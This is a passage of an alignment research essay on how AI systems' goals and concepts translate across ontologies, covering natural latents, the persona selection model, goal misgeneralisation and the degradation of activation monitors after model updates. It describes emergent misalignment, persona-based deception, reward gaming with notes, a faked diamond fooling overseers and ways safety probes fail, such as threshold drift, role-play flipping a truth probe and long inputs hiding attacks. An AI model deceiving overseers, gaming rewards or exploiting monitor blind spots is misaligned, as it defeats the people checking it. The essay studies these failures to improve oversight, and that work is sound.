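Turner's argument establishes that, for present systems, a reward function is not evidence of a matching utility function inside the network, but it doesn't establish that networks contain only shards. The maze network tends to choose between the cheese and the corner according to the layout, which fits shard theory well. Gemma's preference vector influences choices between many kinds of task, which is closer to a common scale of value, although the vector's scores change with the character the model is playing.

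Reflection could bring the translation problem back in a harder form. De Blanc assumed that the old utilities were known, but an agent with shards would have to infer them from its own habits, in whatever ontology it had by then. If the corridor agent that only follows the rule "move right" tried to infer its goal, it would face the same difficulty as an outside observer, since its past choices fit more than one goal, and it may have no better evidence about itself.

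## The argument that trained systems already share human concepts

Both problems arise only when two models describe the world in different terms. But a language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may have acquired their concepts. If so, people could tell it in words what they value, without translating between ontologies.

### Words as pointers

A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that English sentences would be enough to locate the right variables. Another objected that two minds can use the same word for different concepts. A person's concept of a fusion generator might include safety features, while an AI's more abstract concept might cover only the most efficient way to produce fusion. Physicists kept the words "gravity" and "electricity" even when their explanations of them changed. Similarly, an AI and the woman with the scarf could agree about every case of happiness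 they had discussed but disagree about the next one.

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* separates the question of what a statement refers to in a mind's model from the question of how far two models can come to agree on it. People evidently do agree on the meaning of most words. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear it. Picking one of eight candidates takes 3 bits of information, compared with about 20 for one of a million. Words are therefore good pointers if an AI has much the same short list of candidates as we do, and poor ones if its list is far longer or leaves out the human concept.

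### How far language models imitate people

Wentworth wrote that the pointers problem does not apply to AI that purely imitates people. A base model, trained only to predict text, comes close to this. It can continue a story about someone who wants to please a ghost, whether or not "ghost" refers to anything in the world. Developers then post-train the model to give responses they prefer, after which it no longer purely imitates people.

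In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued an unfinished user message. The user asks for a harmless puzzle if a coin lands heads or a harmful program if it lands tails, and the message breaks off before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, the base model typically gave each result about 50%, as would be expected from a real user's fair coin. Post-training evidently gave the model a preference that affected its predictions even when it was writing the user's words.

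A system could stop imitating people and still keep human concepts. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared people's and models' representations of 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than models without this training. So at least for these words, training that went beyond pure imitation didn't make the models' concepts less like human ones.

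### Natural latents

Learning from human text is one reason a system might share our concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theory gives another, which also applies to agents that learned in quite different ways. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, each of which can be a large collection of observations. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λ, which is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

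- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

In Wentworth's example of a gas in a box, the temperature is a natural latent. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one part of the gas by examining a distant part, and either part is enough to measure the temperature. In practice this redundancy is usually approximate, meaning that the latent Λ has low entropy (little remaining uncertainty) given either observable.

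The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of whichever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

Naturalness is sufficient because X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so it is information they share, and Bob's latent must include everything they share. It is also necessary. Suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn any more about it from X₂. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob could equally have used X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's latent too.

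If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the theorem partly answers the pointers problem, because the person's natural latents have counterparts in the AI's model even if nobody designed the model to contain them. The theorem also applies when one agent changes its theory. Suppose de Blanc's temperature agent adopts a quantum theory that makes the same predictions about two distant thermometers as the old theory and explains why they agree. The new theory's variables must then determine the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell add that such a translation exists only in principle, and that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

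### A thousand flips of a coin

Suppose Alice flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treats each half of 500 flips as one observable. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. If the first half contains 300 heads, she estimates the bias as 0.6, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

The second half would give her an equally precise estimate. But neither half determines the exact bias, which could have any number of decimal places, so the exact bias does not satisfy redundancy. If she instead rounds the bias to the nearest tenth, she can be about 98% sure from the first half alone that the rounded bias is 0.6, because her estimate of 0.6 is more than two standard errors from 0.55 and 0.65.

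However, rounding weakens mediation. If Alice knows only that the bias is between 0.55 and 0.65, she should still expect more heads in the second half after seeing an unusually large number in the first. Finer rounding would reduce this problem but make the rounded value harder to recover. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error in a similar case. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second result leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first. Their theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within twice that, about 0.12 bits. The uncertainty is low because the result is in real doubt only when the bias is close to 0.5.

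The friend's happiness is a harder case. With the earlier figures for his smiles, one smile raises the probability that he is happy to only 0.75. If each observable covered ten separate occasions, and he was happy on all of them or none, the best guess from either set would be right about 99% of the time. But this assumes that the smiles are independent given his happiness. If he is a polite man who smiles at everyone, his manners also connect the two sets of occasions. Both sets might then reveal how readily he smiles rather than whether he is happy.

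### Which human concepts qualify

The theorem guarantees a translation for natural latents, but it does not establish that the things people value are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly discussing gases, dogs and trees but rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. The post lists concepts on which to check the mathematics, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but it reports no experiment and leaves the derivations for later.

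Some replies suggest that many everyday concepts will fail the check. One reader doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because stools, office chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. An agent that never sits might have no use for the category. The author agreed that sense organs, experience and goals affect which concepts an agent acquires, but hoped that a few concepts are so useful that almost every agent will acquire them.

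One reader worried that a superintelligent AI could have our concept of honesty and think of people as we think of ants. We don't call a person dishonest for setting a trap that deceives ants into carrying poison home, perhaps because we don't think of ants as beings we communicate with. Another reader argued that "dishonest" contains a negative judgement, which is why the word seems wrong for an ambush in a justified war. If so, an AI would have to share some of our values before it could fully share the concept, and we couldn't give it those values just by using the word.

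### Comparing representations

Researchers have also measured how similar different networks' representations are. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that minds tend to arrive at the same concepts.

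Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity scores rise with a network's width even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the inputs so that, for example, pictures no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations then disappeared.

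After the correction, networks still shared significantly more nearest neighbours than chance would produce, even when one was a vision network and the other a language network. Among 1,001 inputs, two unrelated networks should share on average 10/1,000, or 1%, of each input's 10 nearest neighbours. However, the distances between inputs did not match. Two networks might both place a smile closer to a laugh than to a frown but differ in how much closer. A word could still pick out roughly the same group of cases in both, but a goal that depends on distances, such as one set by a goal image in a JEPA planner, would not carry over.

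Researchers still dispute what this remaining agreement means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the contrast between the measures of neighbours and of overall arrangement is hard to interpret, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that apparent convergence may partly be spurious correlation, and suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

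A comparison with people bears more directly on the pointers problem. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (*The Grounding Gap*, 2026) gave 21 language models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations of each. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, emotions and internal states, social content, and verbal associations, then checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97, but no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

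The gap was much smaller when the researchers directly asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as how strongly each word relates to emotion or morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models did better. The researchers also found features inside Gemma models that tracked some of these dimensions, and steering along those features made the models produce more associations of the matching kind.

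These results partly support the argument that words can locate human concepts. The models seem to have much of the relevant information, and an explicit question retrieves it. But an AI pursuing a goal won't be answering a question about emotion at every step, and the associations it makes unprompted may differ from ours. The experiment doesn't show that such differences would lead it to misapply the concepts, since someone can associate "justice" mainly with other words and still recognise an injustice.

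### Goals given as a character

Designers could also specify a goal by describing someone who has it, which is one way to read the persona selection model. According to this account, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires it. For example, predicting how a story about two colleagues who want the same job will continue requires keeping track of their beliefs and desires. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues argue that its traits largely explain how an AI assistant behaves.

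One piece of evidence is the way narrow training spreads. When researchers train a model to write insecure code without telling the user, it may also begin to express a wish to harm people. On the persona selection model, each example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 99% to a helpful Assistant, who would write insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and 1% to a malicious one, who would do so 50% of the time. After one example, the probability of the malicious character is

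(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

After a second example, the probability is about 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might have written it equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 1%. Consistent with this, experiments show that changing the prompts to request insecure code prevents the broader change in behaviour. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all post-training as this kind of updating, because models also learn some new things in post-training.

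Written descriptions can change the character too. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Marks and colleagues see Anthropic's constitution for Claude partly as an attempt to create a new type of AI character for training to draw on. This character can have traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory.

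If this works, it gives designers what Demski called a compressed pointer. They select a character who cares about people's happiness, and the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about such people, so designers don't have to find the variable for happiness or write a utility function that uses it. Gilg and colleagues found that Gemma's preference scores reversed when it played an evil character, which also suggests that the values belong partly to the character.

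The designers still have to select the right character. A sincere friend and a flatterer might both choose the scarf, so rewarding that choice doesn't distinguish them. The model's knowledge of people helps only if it makes the sincere friend the more likely explanation for the choice, or if training includes a case where the two would act differently.

A character may also not account for everything the system does. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Bob whenever a user asks about those Games, and the user would be misled even though neither character lied. Making both characters honest would not prevent this deception, because it comes from whatever mechanism chooses between them.

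They are unsure how complete their model is. They expect much larger amounts of post-training to create more room for goals that don't come from any character, although they did not notice their model becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. In one study, fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained AI model were specific to it, which suggests that post-training mostly reuses human concepts. But reused features may be easier to interpret and so easier to find.

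### When the system's concepts exceed ours

In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock (March 2026) accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but objects that it would fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. The training data contains no real superintelligence for the model to imitate. Developers would have to produce one by other means, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, and the system would acquire concepts that no person has. He illustrates this by asking what a virtuous character from 2026 would think about doing various things to humanity's "greenge", a word he made up.

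This is an ontological crisis for the character because its values refer to human concepts, and the system has to extend them to a model that contains many other concepts. People would face the same task if they became superintelligent, but Bostock argues that they would extend their values by a different learning process and so would probably reach different results. He compares this to shooting a paintball and then an arrow at a wall in the dark, where the arrow is unlikely to hit the paint. He also doubts that there is a simple, natural concept of the good for both processes to find, because he considers his own values extremely complex.

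In a footnote, Bostock says that theorems about natural latents don't apply here, because an ASI would predict the world better than people do. This is right in general, since the main theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions. Suppose Alice thinks she is flipping a single coin with a bias of 0.6, but an AI discovers that a machine is alternating between two coins, with biases of 0.9 and 0.3. The AI can predict the flips better than she can, and nothing in its model has to play the role that "the bias" played in hers. It could calculate the average, 0.6, but Alice might have wanted to know the bias of whichever coin was in front of her.

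The footnote doesn't rule out every translation. The theorem requires the agents to agree only about the two observables in question, and Wentworth and Lorell allow them to disagree about others. An AI could know far more physics than we do and still make the same predictions about two thermometers. We therefore have to check whether the guarantee holds for each concept. It is most doubtful where an AI would improve most on our predictions, which may well include predictions about human minds, though a translation might still exist without the guarantee.

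One reply from readers of the post was that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no superintelligent example to follow either, so anyone who rejects AI on these grounds should worry about enhanced people too. The strength of this argument depends on the method of enhancement. Selecting embryos seems less likely to disturb people's values than directly altering adult brains.

Another reply was that the motivations strengthened by post-training would mostly persist as the system became more capable, so the model would not suddenly have to guess what a superintelligence would do. If a powerful system behaved badly, the cause would probably be something already present, such as a character that displayed virtue without caring about it. One commenter objected with the example of a good person who believes that goodness means serving God, then stops believing and concludes that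 goodness means caring about conscious beings. A superintelligent system might likewise reinterpret what its training had been about. The defender of the original view answered that the aim is to produce a system that already cares about what its designers intend, and so would not want to abandon it.

The participants also disagreed about how reinforcement learning would affect the character. One concern was about training that rewards the cleverest of a model's attempts at a problem. The parts of the network that predict human writing well would be less active in attempts cleverer than any human writing, so training might weaken them compared with newly formed parts. The reply was that the new parts would mostly be skills, such as intuition about a kind of problem, and that developers could alternate this training with training on character. Another commenter noted that reinforcement learning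 selects from answers the model could already have produced by luck. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers applies only 10 bits of selection, which limits how much one round can change the character, although many rounds could add up.

Developers might postpone the problem by building AI safety researchers of roughly human ability, which could work on how to align more capable systems. The training data contains plenty of people like that for these characters to imitate. This seems to be the best reply to Bostock's specific objection, because it doesn't require anyone to extrapolate a character beyond human examples. But the AI researchers would then have to solve the extrapolation problem for their successors, or advise against building them.

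## Unfamiliar situations and changing representations

A trained policy may have no utility function to translate, but its behaviour in unfamiliar situations still depends on how its training generalises. This raises much the same question as an ontological crisis, because there can be several ways to extend the old behaviour that fit the old cases equally well.

### Two policies in a longer corridor

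In de Blanc's corridor, an agent whose goal was to be at the right end learned that there were five cells instead of four. Suppose we replace that agent with a trained policy, add a "stop" action, and start every run at the left end. We train the policy in a four-cell corridor and give it a reward of 1 for stopping in the last cell. Training could produce a sensor policy, which moves right until its sensor shows the right end and then stops. It could also produce a counting policy, which moves right three times and then stops.

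With four cells, both policies take the same actions and earn the same reward. With five cells, the sensor policy stops in cell 5 and the counting policy stops in cell 4. These are the two answers de Blanc considered for his agent, though he thought the second was a stretch.

During training, the sensor always shows the right end after three moves. The combination "three moves made, not yet at the end" never occurs, so no reward affects what a policy does in that case. If the combination occurs later, each policy still has a defined response. That response was already fixed by the end of training, though the trainer may not know what it is.

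Some obvious tests wouldn't reveal the difference. If the trainer starts the counting policy in cell 2, its third move takes it into the end wall, and it stops in cell 4, as the sensor policy does. The same thing happens in a three-cell corridor, where both policies stop in cell 3. A trainer who records only where the policy stops needs a longer corridor to see a difference.

The comparison with de Blanc's agent is imperfect. His corridor never changes and his agent discovers that its model was wrong, whereas the policy has no model to correct and is run in a corridor that really is longer. Unlike the policy, de Blanc's agent could also notice that its utility function is undefined for the new states, so a careful designer could have it stop and ask for help.

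At the end of his paper, de Blanc suggests a version of the problem that brings the two cases closer together. He considers giving the agent a single model with utilities for only some of its states, and having it generalise to the rest. In the corridor, the designer would assign utilities to the four-cell states and none to the five-cell states. As before, "be at the right end" and "be three steps from the left end" would both fit the assigned utilities.

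### Armstrong's suggestion

In a short post, which LessWrong's index page dates to January 2016, Stuart Armstrong suggested that the two problems might be the same. In both, an AI has learned to respond to regular features of its environment, and then those features are absent, either because they were never what they seemed (an ontological crisis) or because the environment has changed. He described both errors as imperfect extrapolation from partial training data.

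One reader thought the two problems needed different solutions. An agent in an ontological crisis could keep labelled examples from its past and use them to redefine its concepts in the new model, while an agent outside its training environment may lack the data to do this. The corridor example supports this distinction. If there were five cells all along, the agent can reinterpret its records of past successes, because they still describe real positions in the corridor, but if someone has just added a cell, it has no records of a five-cell corridor to reinterpret.

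Another reader suggested that an agent should redefine its values only when the old and new ontologies lead to the same answers to questions of value. This test would rule out some bad translations, but both goals in the corridor would pass it, because they never differ on four cells.

Armstrong later worked on what he called concept extrapolation, the task of extending a concept to cases where its usual features no longer occur together. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of energy, a concept that wasn't quite the same after relativity but was definitely continuous with the earlier one. Continuity may not be enough, though, since the two corridor policies each continue the old behaviour in a different way.

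### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Real networks do settle such questions in ways their trainers didn't intend. The best-known experiments come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent with the moved coin in that paper was playing CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent generally ignored the moved coin and ran to the right end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

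Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in the new situation but earns little reward because it behaves as if it had a different objective. Their formal definition relies on this as-if description. It compares how probable the agent's path is for something pursuing one of a set of goals and for something following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost.

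The researchers also tested whether the CoinRun agent was trying to move right or to reach the wall beside which the coin always stood. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. But the critic, the component that learns to estimate future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and these values did not differ significantly when a coin was visible. Training on a single reward had produced two different proxies for the coin in the same agent, moving right and reaching the wall.

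In another game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded only for opening chests. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

The CoinRun agent missed the coin much less often when just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. The corridor example shows how so few cases can matter. If 2% of the training corridors have five cells, the sensor policy earns an average reward of 1 and the counting policy earns 0.98, so training can favor the sensor policy. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. But a trainer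 can add such cases only after thinking of the feature that might vary.

This failure can be hard to see from the number of coins an agent collects, because an agent running to the end of the level often bumps into the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper also tests an agent based on concept extrapolation, which kept learning in the test levels without reward information from them. In a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, this agent turned back and got the coin.

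### Recent evidence from agents and language models

Performance in training can't reveal the problem when every training level is like the four-cell corridor. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* separates levels where the intended goal and the proxy require different behavior from levels where they require the same behavior. In its two cheese tasks, every training method scored well on levels where the same behavior serves both goals, including the methods that failed on the other levels.

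*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same optimal policies in every situation that training covers. The four-cell corridor is ambiguous by this definition. The paper proves that training in an ambiguous environment may lead to goal misgeneralisation. The proof doesn't establish which goal a given network will acquire, since that depends on what the learning process favours.

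*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an agent's training history to predict how its goals will generalise to unfamiliar situations. The researchers train agents to pursue one object, or two different objects in successive stages. They then put each agent in an environment with two objects and measure how often it selects one over the other.

Language models face a similar choice when they infer what a person values from examples. Suppose a woman always chooses the present that her friend will enjoy more, and that present always comes in blue paper. A model must then predict whether she will choose an enjoyable present in red paper or a dull one in blue. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests models on cases like this, where a deep value and a superficial preference favour different options. Every model tended to follow the superficial preference,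 whatever its size or developer. Even when instructed to generalise the deep value, the models did this much less often than chance.

These are predictions about a person, so they bear more on the pointers problem than on the models' own goals. The paper also acknowledges that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the deep value. But the result suggests that a model can have the concept of enjoyment and still infer from examples that the woman likes blue paper.

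Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can change a model's behaviour beyond the subject of those examples. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model trained on insecure code can begin to misbehave broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats goal misgeneralisation as related to this effect and lists other narrow subjects that can produce it, including harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes and cheating on rewards.

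The effects of training on good values can spread to other values too. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) measures how fine-tuning a model on one of 66 values changes its support for the others when values conflict. If the original model supports a second value in 60% of the relevant scenarios and the fine-tuned model does so in 80%, the score is 0.5 because training closed half of the gap to 100%. A score of −1 means that the fine-tuned model never supports the second value. Fine-tuning consistently moved models towards the targeted value, but a developer who wants to change only that value has to check the others.

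### A crisis for the monitor

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed network in changing surroundings, but the network's internal representations can also change. This matters to developers who monitor a network with a probe or steer it with a vector.

The earlier probe for whether a character in a story is happy had weights (2, −1), so an unhappy story with activations (0, 1) scored −1. Suppose further training swaps the two activations, so that the story now produces (1, 0), and the later layers adjust to the swap. The model continues the story exactly as before, but the old probe now gives the story a score of 2, which means "happy".

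Steering also fails. Adding (2, −1) to the new activations gives (3, −1), which the network treats as it used to treat (−1, 3). The original probe would have scored (−1, 3) at −5, so a vector meant to make the character happier has made the character more miserable.

The network has had no ontological crisis, because its parts changed together. But the network and its monitor, taken as one system, meet all four premises for a crisis. The network's activations are identifiable variables, the probe's score depends only on them, the decision to block or allow an output depends on the score, and an update changes the network without changing the probe. As with the household robot's reward head after the rotation, the probe always returns a number, so nothing signals the failure. The developers have to translate the probe themselves.

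### What updates do to a probe

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often this happens. He trained probes on two language models to detect things such as harmful requests and private information, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. He scored them by AUC, which for harmful requests is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

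The result depended on the type of update. Quantization, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights did so in about 43% of tests, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. Fine-tuning also left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.7, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for private information degraded the most.

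The information usually survived. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. He could also repair the old probes without new labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map A from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe h to the result:

score(x) = h(A · x)

Here x is an activation in the new model. This has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, but Duan's map is much easier to find, because he could observe both models' activations on the same prompts. The method repaired all 111 cases that needed it in the set he tested, although a case counted as repaired if its AUC recovered half of the loss or rose above 0.7.

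A probe can still work after the direction it measures has rotated substantially. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that safety directions rotated by 30° to 35° when developers distilled a model (trained it on another model's outputs), but the probes' AUC changed by about 0.01 or less. Geometry partly explains this. If the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts is 10 units and its direction rotates by 30°, the old probe still measures a gap of 10 × cos 30° ≈ 8.7. A 90° rotation, as in the household robot example, would reduce the measured gap to 0.

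However, a monitor with a good AUC can still fail if its scores shift. Suppose harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, harmful ones score 6 and 7, and the monitor flags any score of 5 or more. If an update adds 3 to every score, the harmful prompts still score highest and the AUC is still 1, but the monitor now flags two of the three harmless prompts. Adding a constant to every score would not change an agent's choice between options, but it can change what a monitor flags because the monitor compares each score with a fixed threshold.

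Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this in updates to public language models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. After an update, the rate rose as high as 15.12%, yet no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main tests. Duan's criteria would have raised no alarm. The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group but in only two of nine in the second. In one test it fell by at least half, making the monitor too permissive. The two groups differed in the kind of update and the prompt format, so the cause of the contrast is unclear.

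Developers can repair this fault with little effort by using the scores of stored harmless prompts to choose a new threshold. Doing so restored the intended rate in all nine tests in the first group. This is a smaller repair than Duan's, and it works only if prompts' scores along the old direction still rank them correctly in the new model.

### Changes within a conversation

A probe can also fail when nobody has updated the model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a direction in Gemma 3 that separates true answers from false ones. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, their first probe scored the false answers as true. The probe may have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary use is nearly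 always the true one.

They therefore trained a second probe with opposite-day examples included and measured its margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's score, totaled over the questions. The researchers then gave the model the script of a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the model's consciousness. The model's accuracy on the consciousness questions also fell, from 86% to 36% by the researchers' answer key, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

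This differs from a rotation, which would have affected the general questions too. Reversing the probe's sign would correct the scores for consciousness but make the scores for the general questions wrong. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the scores swung with the side the model was taking. Science fiction stories changed the scores much less. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs. This fits the finding that Gemma's preference scores reversed when it played an evil character.

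Either explanation is a problem for someone monitoring the model. A lie detector that relies on this direction could fail to flag a false statement that suits the role. Steering was also unreliable, since adding the same vector at different points in a conversation sometimes had opposite effects. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and the steering experiments changed different parts of the text from those the probe had read, so the results don't establish that the model uses the factuality direction to choose its answers.

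A probe can also fail on long inputs because its rule for combining scores suits only short texts, even if the direction it uses still means the same thing. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, Google DeepMind found that standard probes that average over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. If 10 words out of 1,000 each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.05. A probe that took the highest average within a short moving window missed 3%, without training on long inputs.

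### Moving to another model

When developers replace a model with an unrelated one, the old probe may not even fit, because the two models can have different numbers of activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors. If u is the input's activations and v is an anchor's, the angle is

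arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

Every model processes the same anchors, so a probe that reads the angles can be attached to any of the models. A rotation leaves the angles unchanged. In the household robot's old latent state, the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0) is 45°. After the rotation, the vectors become (−1, 1) and (0, 1), which are still 45° apart.

On average, probes moved between models in this way kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance, but results varied widely between tasks. For predicting the right answers to two-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the AUC was 0.962 within a model and 0.959 after transfer. For TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, so the probes kept only about 58% of their advantage. Transfer sometimes failed even though a new probe could easily detect the property in the second model. In those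 cases, the second model therefore had the information but organised it differently, and a developer would discover this only by testing the transferred probe on labelled examples.

Steering vectors seem harder to change than probes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or positive sentiment was never the best one for producing it in any of three models. To see how this can happen, suppose that the activations for true and false statements differ by (1, 1) on average, but the second number also varies for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 4 compared with 1 for the first. If the two numbers vary independently, the best probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of (1, 0.25). Moving a false statement's activations to where those of true statements usually lie still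 requires adding (1, 1).

Probes and steering vectors also need different translations. Sadeghi and Becker mapped the new model's activations back to the old model's to use an old probe, as Duan did, but mapped an old steering vector forward into the new model. They fitted both maps on neutral text without labels. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over chance, while steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance, so the difference is a tendency rather than a firm result, but it is still a reason to test probes and steering vectors separately. If a probe detects false statements in a new model, that is weak evidence that the old steering vector will make the model more truthful.

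## Training signals and what the overseer can see

The pointers problem can arise when developers attach a probe to a trained network, and also during training, when the overseer's ratings determine what the network learns. Suppose a woman rates a policy's choices of presents for her friend by looking at photographs of the friend opening them. She cares about her friend's happiness, but her ratings reflect only her estimate of it. That estimate can be wrong because, as Wentworth notes in *The Pointers Problem*, a smiling face may actually be a rictus grin.

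Suppose she gives 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise. If the policy chooses presents her friend likes, he smiles in 80% of the photographs. If it chooses presents at random and adds a note asking him to smile, he smiles in 95%. An algorithm that has tried both will favour the note. If she discovers a fifth of the notes and gives those photographs 0, the note averages 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is less than 0.8, so training favours choosing presents he likes.

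The pointers problem still applies to the training signal, because none of this depends on what the network contains. But the gap between smiles and happiness does harm only if training finds behaviour that exploits it. A policy that never tried the note could learn from the same ratings to choose good presents. This fits Turner's claim that a loss function need not express what people want.

### The vault and the two reporters

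Sometimes the AI has information that the overseer lacks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train the AI to report that information. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches for actions that are predicted to produce a good-looking video.

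The search might find actions that stop a thief, or actions that let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake. The two videos could look identical, but the predictor has to account for the fake to predict the second one. So the information that the diamond is gone should be somewhere in its calculations.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter only on situations they understand. They hope it will also answer honestly in situations they don't, but two different reporters would fit the answers people provide for training.

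The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. For example, the predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has one variable for where the diamond is. The translator searches the points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault. The human simulator instead works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. Like de Blanc's φ, the direct translator maps from the model that predicts well to the one whose variables people care about.

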